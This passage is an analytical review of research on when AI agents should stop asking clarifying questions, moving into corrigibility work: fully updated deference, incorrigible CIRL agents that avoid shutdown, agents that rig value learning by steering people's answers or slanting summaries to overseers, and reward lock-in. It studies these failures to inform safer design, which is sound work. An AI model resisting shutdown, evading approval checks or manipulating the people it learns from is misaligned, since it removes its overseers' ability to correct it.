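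Dong and colleagues compared their rule with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49.

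That comparison leaves out a stronger alternative, a fixed schedule of 20 questions about every animal and ten about every patient, which scored 14.40 in the same setting. When the penalty per question is this small, stopping early gains little. At a penalty of 0.05, the same schedule scored only 6.00, while the value-of-information rule scored 9.07. The count of 18 also seems to include narrow losses as matches.

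With Gemini, Dong and colleagues varied the cost over a wider range:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

Unless the result in the last row is due to chance, the model overestimated how much it would learn by asking questions. An agent that valued questions accurately would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it would ask only when it expected the benefit of the answer to outweigh the drawbacks of asking.

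The animal game supports the same conclusion. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a guess is right 1% of the time. A yes-or-no answer can at most double that chance, and allowing "maybe" as a third answer can at most triple it. One-step look-ahead therefore values the first question at 0.02 at most, so with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent should guess at once. GPT-4.1 instead asked about 11 questions per animal at that penalty and identified 74% of the animals. The model's overestimates of the questions' value seem to have made up for the rule looking only one question ahead. With a higher penalty, the same overestimates would make it ask too many questions.

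In one pair of examples, the value-of-information rule adjusted to the stakes, which a fixed confidence threshold can't do. With a patient, a 90% threshold stopped the model after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the rule continued to the thirteenth and got it right. With an animal, where a mistake mattered a tenth as much, the rule stopped after about eight questions with the right answer, while the threshold would have kept the model asking until the seventeenth. These are single conversations, but they fit the theory that a model needs more confidence to commit when the stakes are higher.

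It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from stopping at the right time. With ten questions per patient, Gemini made the correct diagnosis 30% of the time. Under the value-of-information rule, it asked 7.6 questions on average and was right 55% of the time. Stopping earlier can't be the main reason for the higher accuracy, so the rule must also have led to better questions or better use of the answers.

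### Comparing a question with a correction

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, REVOIR, which also accounts for the possibility that a user will correct the assistant after it acts. The paper models the conversation as a cooperative game in which the assistant shares the user's goal but is unsure what that goal is, as in the Off-Switch Game.

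In question answering, REVOIR represents the user's possible intentions as five short descriptions written by a language model. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as its credences. Listing intentions in words means the designer doesn't have to supply them in advance, though REVOIR can miss the one the user has in mind.

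To value a question, REVOIR has the model play a user with each of the five intentions and write that user's reply. The model then updates the credences, drafts the answer it would give, and grades that answer against every intention. The value of asking is the average grade minus a length penalty for the exchange. The penalty is zero for messages up to a word limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. REVOIR does this for five candidate questions and asks the best one only if its value exceeds that of answering immediately.

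If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering immediately becomes more attractive. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the user means the 1947 film and 0.4 that they mean the 1994 remake. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction costs $k$. Suppose also that either one would settle the matter. Then

$$V^{\text{ask}} = 1-k, \qquad V^{\text{act}} = 0.6 + 0.4\,(1-k) = 1-0.4k$$

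Acting first is better than asking first for any positive $k$, because the user has to explain only 40% of the time instead of every time.

This changes if a wrong action does harm $h$ before the user can correct it. Acting first is then worth $1 - 0.4(k+h)$, so the assistant should ask whenever $h$ exceeds $1.5k$. A wrong film title does almost no harm. A wrong thermostat setting in the care home makes one resident uncomfortable for a few minutes, so the system could reasonably try a setting and wait for complaints. For the rebuilding, $h$ is 100 times the cost of a consultation, and no correction is possible.

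Before it builds, the system can show the residents a drawing of the wards or a model flat and still use their corrections. If they object, it finds out before it has committed to anything.

### What REVOIR achieved

The question-answering test left little room for improvement. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 out of 1 when it answered immediately, and a version that had already seen the right answer scored 0.619. When user corrections weren't allowed, REVOIR scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions with the tightest word limit, and 0.553 after 5.6 questions with the loosest. The best alternative generated 20 responses at each turn and took a majority vote on whether to ask a question. It scored slightly higher, at 0.564, but used more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR did at any setting.

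Two of the alternatives started from the same kind of credences as REVOIR, so they are a better test of the stopping rule itself. One asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, and scored 0.522 after 3.9 questions, twice as many as REVOIR needed to score 0.537. The other optimized for information gain instead of the quality of the final answer. With the loosest word limit, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536. Both results fit the earlier argument that an agent can waste questions on uncertainty that doesn't affect its decision.

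When users could correct answers, REVOIR with the loosest limit asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections, so total exchanges fell from 5.6 to 3.9. With the tightest limit, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections raised total exchanges to 2.2. With the uncertainty threshold, questions rose to 9.9 because the threshold doesn't account for the possibility that a correction might be easier than another question.

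The second test was household planning. An assistant using Llama-3.1-70B carried out tasks such as making an omelette in a simulated home, for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without any example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the same two groups. That was about the same as an assistant that always asked, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions. These figures are for the best-performing version of REVOIR's credence updating.

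Each question in this test carried a penalty of only 0.0005, so one was worth asking if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points. Yet more than 40% of preferences went unmet. REVOIR probably missed some useful questions, or its plans didn't make good use of the answers.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

A model that reasons for longer may ask fewer clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using a standard prompt that lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the question.

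All three are their makers' smaller models, so larger ones may behave differently. The finding still matters for an agent that can both think and ask, because doing more of one can mean doing less of the other. For example, the care home system could study its transcripts for hours and produce an excellent plan for wards without asking any residents about front doors.

When Gemini had to answer immediately, it often listed the actor from every version of the film, which removed the need to ask which version the user meant. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers outscored all the methods that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise long answers that covered several readings. Covering every reading may be a good way to answer a question about films, but it wouldn't work for the company, which can't build both the wards and the flats.

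### Training a model to know when it knows enough

REVOIR simulates so many conversations that, on the smallest model, it used four to eight times as many tokens as the standard prompt. Training can instead teach a model to recognise when to stop. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) did this using pairs of nearly identical conversations that call for opposite decisions.

The researchers' main test was medical diagnosis. They found simulated doctor-patient conversations in which one answer raised a separate model's chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled these "stop". They then had GPT-4o replace the last question with a less useful one until that chance was below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each label, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the conversations, reasons and labels.

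The pairs prevent the model from learning a shortcut. In three conversations that Liu and colleagues examined closely, a model with ordinary training became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on pairs became more likely to stop when the decisive answer arrived. In the full test, its stopping points led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions, with the average length kept the same. The original model and the one with ordinary training did little better than the fixed number overall, and did worse than it on skin conditions, which were not in the training data. CaRT kept a smaller advantage there. It also improved results on competition mathematics, where the model had to decide when to stop thinking.

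The evidence for the written reasons is weaker. When the researchers asked models to tell complete conversations from altered ones, the original model was right 57% of the time, one trained on pairs alone 85%, and one trained on pairs and reasons only 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons still improved the model's internal representations, because a simple classifier using those representations reached 77%, compared with 65% without reasons. But that comparison used about 30 conversations, and the margins of error overlap widely.

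CaRT also has no setting for the stakes. In its labels, the same jump in accuracy is enough to stop, whether a mistake would lose 10 or 10,000. To make the model more cautious, a designer would have to relabel the data and retrain the model.

In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron propose a use closer to value interpretation. In maternal health programmes, an AI agent would turn officials' instructions into a goal for software that allocates resources, and would ask the officials about their priorities before committing to a plan. So far, Liu and Gottron report evidence only from the simulated diagnoses.

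### Rewarding useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the rewards it receives. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first is for useful questions. A fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the question earns more if the reply made the correct answer more likely. The second depends on whether the request was really ambiguous:

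| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This second reward sets a threshold for asking. If $p$ is the probability that the request is ambiguous, asking earns $0.3p - 0.3(1-p)$ on average and not asking earns $-0.3p$, so asking is better when $p$ is above one third. Raising 0.3 to 0.6 would make this reward count for more in training but wouldn't change the threshold, because the size of the reward cancels out.

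The main test used questions about financial tables. For example, a user might ask for a company's operating loss without saying which year. The results below are for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The score measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Training | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both extra rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
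| No reward for useful questions | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No reward for asking at the right time | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked and scored 0.581. With the standard prompt, the untrained model asked about 41.0% of clear requests and 32.9% of ambiguous ones, which is worse than asking at random.

Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, an error rate of 26% on clear requests means that about three in five of the trained model's questions are unnecessary. That may be acceptable, because the second reward favours asking even when a request is probably clear. But the designer fixed that preference during training, so a user who finds questions more tiresome than the designer expected can't adjust it as they could adjust REVOIR's word limit. The results also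 come from a single training run.

### Simulated people and invented costs

In all these experiments, a language model or another program with access to the correct intention or the patient's case played the user. The GPT-4o user in CIGAsk's training always has access to the intended meaning and cooperates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a less helpful user that sometimes replied "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still had an advantage when the user gave this reply 20% of the time.

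Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared their simulated user with nine people, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, including 90% of the cases where it had accepted the answer but only 44% of those where it had rejected it. In six cases, the simulated user was right to object, because the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the person was supposed to have meant. An assistant that acts first and relies on corrections needs people to notice such mistakes.

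The agents' credences are the models' own estimates. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. They could check only how often the option rated most likely was correct, because nobody knows the right probabilities.

The experimenters also chose the penalty for each question without measuring how much real users mind being asked, and that choice can change which method does best. With Gemini, the value-of-information rule led by 1.36 at a penalty of 0.05 and trailed by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty is a simplification, since the tenth question probably annoys a user more than the first.

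Mistakes in these tests lose points but do no lasting damage, even when an assistant's answer ends the simulated conversation. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that includes more of what matters for real actions. At each moment, an agent can stay silent, ask, offer help that the user can reject, or act. Staying silent has a value of its own, because the agent may learn more and can still act later. The framework also keeps a record of what the user has permitted, which changes only when the agent has verified consent, not when it becomes more confident. Tang and colleagues don't test whether agents that follow the framework stop at better times.

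### Testing an irreversible commitment

An experiment on irreversible commitment would need real people and a decision they can't undo. For example, researchers could tell an AI system to choose a "comfortable" chair that each participant will keep for years. The system could ask any number of questions, each taking up some of the participant's time, before ordering one of two very different chairs. The participant would then use both for a month and say which they preferred, but would keep only the one the system ordered. This gives the researchers a correct reading of "comfortable" to score against without giving the system a second chance. The score should depend only on the chair, so that the system can't gain by hedging as Gemini did.

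The researchers should then change only the stakes. A system that asks as many questions about a cushion as about a chair isn't taking the stakes into account, even if it chooses well on average. The researchers should also include some participants who want something neither description covers, since a system given only complete lists may never learn to recognize an incomplete one.

When the stakes are higher, errors must be rarer, and it takes more trials to show that they are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a system commits wrongly less than 1% of the time, researchers would need about 300 error-free trials. They would need about 15,000 trials for the credence of 0.9998 that the care home system should reach when an error loses 10,000. Giving away that many chairs is impractical, so researchers would have to test the most serious commitments partly in simulation and use smaller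 trials with real people to check that the simulated answers are realistic.

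## What if the agent stops while confident in the wrong interpretation?

When the care home system commits at a lead of four, it estimates a 3.3% chance that it has chosen the wrong building. That estimate assumes that each answer points to the correct reading 70% of the time. Suppose the answers are uninformative, perhaps because the residents care about something that neither reading describes. Each answer is then effectively a coin toss, but one reading still eventually gains a lead of four, after 16 consultations on average. The system then commits with 96.7% confidence, although it is wrong half the time.

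The table shows what happens at other accuracy levels if the system still assumes 70% and waits for a lead of four.

| True accuracy of an answer | Chance of building wrongly | Expected consultations | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.60 | 16.5% | 13.4 | 29.9 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 16.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.40 | 83.5% | 13.4 | 96.9 |
| 0.30 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 106.1 |

A shared misconception can push accuracy below one half. Residents who want to live as they choose might still favour the wards if they have heard, wrongly, that the flats will be unheated. At 40% accuracy, the system is wrong about 84% of the time.

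Raising the threshold doesn't help. If the answers are no better than chance, waiting for a lead of seven takes 49 consultations on average and raises the credence to 0.997, but the system is still wrong half the time. If the answers are 40% accurate, the higher threshold makes things worse, and the system builds the wrong thing 94% of the time.

A system can sometimes detect worthless answers because they disagree with each other more often than good ones. Suppose it starts with even odds that the answers are either 70% accurate or worthless, and 16 of them split ten to six for A. Its credence that they are informative falls to 0.41, and its credence in A is 0.69, instead of the 0.967 it would be if the system assumed 70% accuracy. But answers that are 30% accurate disagree with each other exactly as often as answers that are 70% accurate, so the system couldn't tell the two apart by analyzing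 the answers alone. It would need other evidence, such as how residents behave after living in both kinds of room.

### Fully updated deference

People may not be able to correct the agent, because it may no longer have a reason to defer to them. In the Off-Switch Game, an uncertain robot leaves the decision to the human because the human knows something it doesn't. This reason disappears once the agent expects to learn nothing more from humans, which is known as the *problem of fully updated deference*. The agent may still be uncertain at that point, but if it can't resolve the uncertainty, it will choose whatever does best on average across the remaining possibilities, just as if its designers had given it one fixed goal. If it can foresee this point, it already has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

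*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has come to believe people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. When its makers try to shut it down, it asks them which colour they like. Once they answer, they have nothing left to teach it.

In an exchange with Russell reported in the same article, Yudkowsky says that the AI stops learning when further information is no longer worth what it takes to get it, which can happen well before the AI is certain. The care home system stops for the same reason at a lead of four. A good stopping rule therefore also brings the agent to a point where it sees no further reason to listen to the human. The agent may also reach that point without the human's help. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that if the agent has another source for the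 same information, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from that source and only then decide.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the Off-Switch Game. In Carey's game, there is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of those cases, the AI takes an action that loses 50, although nobody can gain more than 2 in the game. Letting the human recommend a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty AI evaluates the recommendation with the same faulty function and sees no reason to follow it. The expected result is negative whatever the human does.

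### Is this only a problem of bad assumptions?

The researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that the argument combines two separate problems. In the usual example, the AI gives the true human values a probability of zero from the start, and everyone agrees that an AI with such a prior will go wrong. The second problem is an AI that considers the true values possible but refuses to shut down because it expects to serve them better than people would. Shutting it down would be a mistake if it is right, and otherwise it has a false belief, which should be less common in more capable systems. Vendrov allowed that developers might find it too expensive to keep a system's beliefs accurate, but he considered that a different objection.

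The care home example supports his first point. If the answers really are 70% accurate, the system's error rate is 3.3%, so residents benefit when it overrules a manager who is right nine times in ten. If the answers are worthless, the system makes the same calculation, but its error rate is 50%. However, greater intelligence may not fix this kind of mistake, because part of the error lies in the system's rule for turning answers into values, and a more capable system might just apply the wrong rule more efficiently.

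Paul Christiano responded that uncertainty about values doesn't keep an AI correctable once it has seen all the evidence, so designers still need a way of learning values that eventually gives the right answer. Many researchers think this is very hard. They are interested in correctable AI because they hoped it would spare them from solving this problem, and the argument from fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't remove the need to solve it. Christiano also thought there was still reason for optimism if full updating is a long way off, or if the science of human values keeps up with AI. Vendrov largely agreed and said they still disagreed only about how best to explain the problem.

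Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how bad the final answer would be. Russell argues that if the AI ended up with values 0.1% different from ours, we would probably still do much better than we would on our own. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule we can now state would settle far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* says the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The bottom row of the table above is a small example of such a model, because more answers only make the system more confident in the wrong reading.

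### Objections as evidence of a missing reading

Another reply is that a good reasoner would never finish updating in this sense. Suppose the AI is almost sure that people will welcome its plan, but they are horrified. Either something very improbable has happened or the AI's list of hypotheses is incomplete. The second explanation soon becomes more plausible, so the AI should look for interpretations it has missed.

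*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this built for a robot arm. In one example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model of what people care about doesn't include distance from the table. Most methods would look for whichever known preference best fits the push. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates a number, $\beta$, for how closely the person's actions fit each known preference. If $\beta$ is low for all of them, the robot infers that none of them explains the push.

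A robot can mistake a preference it can't represent for slight noise in the person's movements. The more preferences it can represent, the easier it is to find one that roughly fits, so it needs more varied input to discover that none of them fits everything.

The same mistake is easy to make in the care home. Suppose the residents are most comfortable when they are useful to others, and the system makes each of them choose between buildings A and B. Their answers will split evenly and look like noise. The missing reading is much easier to detect if residents can reject both buildings. Suppose that under either listed reading, a resident would reject the right building 30% of the time and the wrong one 70% of the time, independently. A resident would reject both 21% of the time, and the chance of ten in a row doing so is about one in six million. The designer therefore has to let people give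 answers that the model doesn't expect.

### Could the agent stop when it likes the answer?

So far the system has been mistaken but impartial. Suppose instead that it would prefer Reading A to be correct, perhaps because wards are easier to run. It might stop as soon as A leads by four but keep asking whenever B leads, like someone who seeks medical opinions until one suits them.

A system that updates correctly can gain very little in this way, by its own estimate. Its expected future credence must equal its present credence, because if it expected to become more confident in A, it should be more confident already. Let $q$ be the chance that its credence in A ever reaches 0.967, at which point it stops. In all other cases its credence is at least 0, so

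$$0.5 \;\ge\; 0.967\,q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \le 0.517$$

The biased rule achieves exactly this. If A is correct, A is certain to lead by four at some point. If B is correct, the chance that A ever leads by four is $(3/7)^4$, or 3.4%. The average is 51.7%, less than two percentage points above the impartial rule's 50%, and in the other 48% of cases the system never stops consulting.

This limit holds only if the system is right about its evidence. If the answers are no better than coin flips, A will eventually lead by four, whichever reading is correct. A system that stops only for A would reach that lead within 100 consultations 69% of the time, and it would report the same credence of 0.967 as a system that stops for either reading. The owners could prevent this by setting the stopping rule for both readings before the first consultation and recording every answer.

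### When the agent can influence the answers

The limit also assumes that the evidence is about something the system can't change. Suppose "correct" means whatever the residents' council endorses after trying both kinds of room, and people tend to endorse the room they tried last. The council will choose A with probability 0.8 if it tries the wards last, and 0.2 if it tries the flats last. Once the order is fixed, the system can't expect its credence in A to rise or fall, but by choosing the order it chooses whether that credence starts at 0.8 or 0.2.

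The system has a reason to influence which reading the council endorses if one reading is easier to satisfy. Suppose it can score 100 by building wards if the council endorses A, but only 40 by building flats if the council endorses B. A trial that orders the wards and flats at random gives each reading a 50% chance of endorsement, for an expected score of 70. Putting the wards last raises the chance of A to 80% and the expected score to 88. The system could describe either trial as learning what the residents want.

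*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values from people might steer their answers toward the values it already favors. It might choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, use leading questions or, in extreme cases, threaten them or take over the channel that carries their answers.

His main example is an agent that gives even odds to two views: that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which view is right first. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5 because it thinks there is an even chance that death is right. If it could get either answer, asking would be worth 2, so it should ask. But if it already knows the answer will be "cake" and still keeps its odds even until it hears this, asking is worth only 1, because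 it would then bake a single cake. The agent therefore avoids asking and causes three deaths.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the agent's expected credence in any set of values. An agent that knew the answer would be "cake" would have to value cake already. He shows that this isn't enough, because an agent can leave its expected credences unchanged and still affect which values go with which facts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that wants its own side to win. A coin toss determines whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, but it reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much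 easier than winning. Armstrong's full rule therefore requires that the expected credence stay the same given any fact. He doesn't know how to build an agent that follows it, and thinks the rule may be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the expected result, and *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the environment. They tested the difference in a small simulated world where a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker, which has a reward of 10, or a doctor, which has a reward of 1. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1, and the experimenters count the mother's answer as correct. An ordinary agent adopts the first answer it gets. A second agent pursues whatever the mother would say if asked, so its choice of which parent to ask can't change its goal.

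| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | Asks the mother anyway | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and they may disagree | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

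In the second row, the agent never starts deliberating, because it knows what it would learn, and learning it would make the agent do worse by its own measure. To an observer, the agent might simply seem decisive.

The other agent's method works for any learning process. Designers could tell an AI to pursue the goal that people would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The AI could still interfere with what they write, but it would gain nothing. For the care home, the target could be what the council would have endorsed if an outside body had run the trial in a random order. The system would then have to estimate an event that never happened, and the designers would have to define the trial, the council and "endorse" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that such definitions may be very hard to write.

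### Human approval before commitment

The owners could require the manager's approval before building starts. If the manager is right nine times in ten, as before, and a refusal means building the other plan, requiring approval has the same expected loss as referral, 10. Without approval, the expected loss is 3.3 if the system's model is right and 50 if the answers are worthless. Requiring approval is therefore better if there is more than about a 14% chance that the answers are worthless.

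Approval works better if a refusal leads to an investigation instead of an automatic switch. Suppose the investigation adds 20 to the loss and settles the matter. If the system's model is right, approval lowers the expected loss from 3.3 to 2.8, because occasional needless investigations do less harm than the errors they prevent. If the answers are worthless, approval lowers the loss from 50 to 15.

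These figures assume that the manager has an independent view. A manager who sees only a summary that favours wards with 0.967 credence will probably approve it, and one who has heard the same breakfast rumours as the residents will make the same mistake. The system may also influence the manager by choosing what the summary includes.

The AI may also try to avoid the check, because it expects to be right more often than the manager. Carey finds that hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown instruction raises the value of his game from below zero to 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the shutdown button, the faulty version takes it and the expected value is negative again. Rewarding the AI for accepting a shutdown doesn't solve this either. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, while a reward equal to what it would otherwise have received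 leaves it willing to avoid the button for any small gain.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown commands strict priority over any benefit from other tasks. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility, or openness to correction, across a broad class of problems. It is simpler not to give the system the authority to build, so that the approval doesn't depend on the system's goals.

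A guarantee of good behaviour may also not cover the cases where approval is most useful. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if, among other conditions, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knows everything the human has observed. The care home's manager is worth asking because she has observed things that the system hasn't, so the proof doesn't cover her case.

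### Staged commitment

The company could build one wing first. Suppose this adds a loss of 5 through delay and disruption, a wrong wing loses 10, and life in the wing would expose a wrong reading 80% of the time. If $e$ is the chance that the system has chosen wrongly, building in stages has an expected loss of

$$5 + e\,(0.8\times 10 + 0.2\times 100) = 5 + 28e$$

Building everything at once has an expected loss of $100e$, so building in stages is better if $e$ is above about 7%. Stages would be a waste if the system's own figure of 3.3% were right, but they are worthwhile if there is at least an 8% chance that the answers are worthless.

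*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a measure of uncertainty should be judged partly by whether it triggers while recovery is still possible. Here the warning could come too late, because residents might enjoy the nurses' attention for six months and miss their front doors only in the second year, when the other wings are already up. A stage can also be harder to reverse than it looks. Once the company has laid shared foundations and hired ward staff, changing the plan would lose more than the wing itself.

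In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a gradual handover of authority to a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, it obeys less than it should, while if the model includes irrelevant features, it obeys more. Designers who want to err towards obedience should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

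They also propose that the robot obey every order for an initial period and use those orders to test its model. In their set-up, a robot with a good model can find preferences that make sense of almost any single order. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing.

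That method needs a series of similar decisions, and the home will be rebuilt only once. The system could use smaller choices about meals or visiting hours instead, but success with those may be little evidence of success with walls. Carey also uses this proposal to illustrate that, in general, a system built to catch some kinds of modelling error remains uncorrectable when it makes other kinds.

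### Reopening the question

A commitment made under one model of the world may stop making sense under a better one, just as "comfort" did when the system learned to distinguish A from B. The owners could state in advance what would reopen the decision, such as a reading that nobody had considered or complaints that were very unlikely under the model. Reopening it before building starts might delay the project by a few weeks. After that, the walls stay where they are, and reopening it can change only the staffing, the rules and the company's next home.

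The owners could have the system reopen the question only when a new reading could change the plan. If an investigation loses 20 and a wrong building loses 100, a new reading justifies investigating only if its credence is above about 0.2 and some other building would suit it. But that credence comes from the system's model, which may itself be wrong. The owners should therefore also let the manager or the council reopen the question without the system's agreement.

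This protection has a cost of its own. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A system that has settled on A would do badly by its present goal if people later switched it to B, so it has a reason to prevent the complaints that would trigger a review. Armstrong proposes to remove this incentive by compensating the agent for the change. If its goal changes from $u$ to $v$, its new score is

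$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

The second term subtracts the score the agent expects under the new goal, and the third adds the score it would have expected under the old one. The agent therefore expects the same score whether or not its goal changes, so it has no reason to encourage or resist the change.

But an agent that is indifferent to a change also won't prepare for it. Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and might not preserve its ability to update. The care home system could leave out the pipes that kitchens would need, to save a trivial sum, even if it knew that a switch to B was likely. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates, so the method doesn't rely on the agent already trying to serve human values. But it leaves keeping people well informed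 to the original goal, so an agent could accept every correction without ever telling anyone that it needs one.

It is also unclear whose view should count in a review. After three years in the wards, the residents may have come to like them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how counting people's changed views can reward an AI for changing them. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at 100. An AI that counts the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps. An AI that counts only his initial ratings won't. But if Bob was already a believer when the second AI learned his preferences, it will keep him a believer, which the paper calls "reward lock-in".

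Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it would often have the AI do nothing. If the care home company reviews its building by asking only the current residents, their answers will favour whatever it built. Relying on the original interviews may hold people to wishes they no longer have. The company could also ask people who are about to move in, since the building hasn't yet changed what they want.
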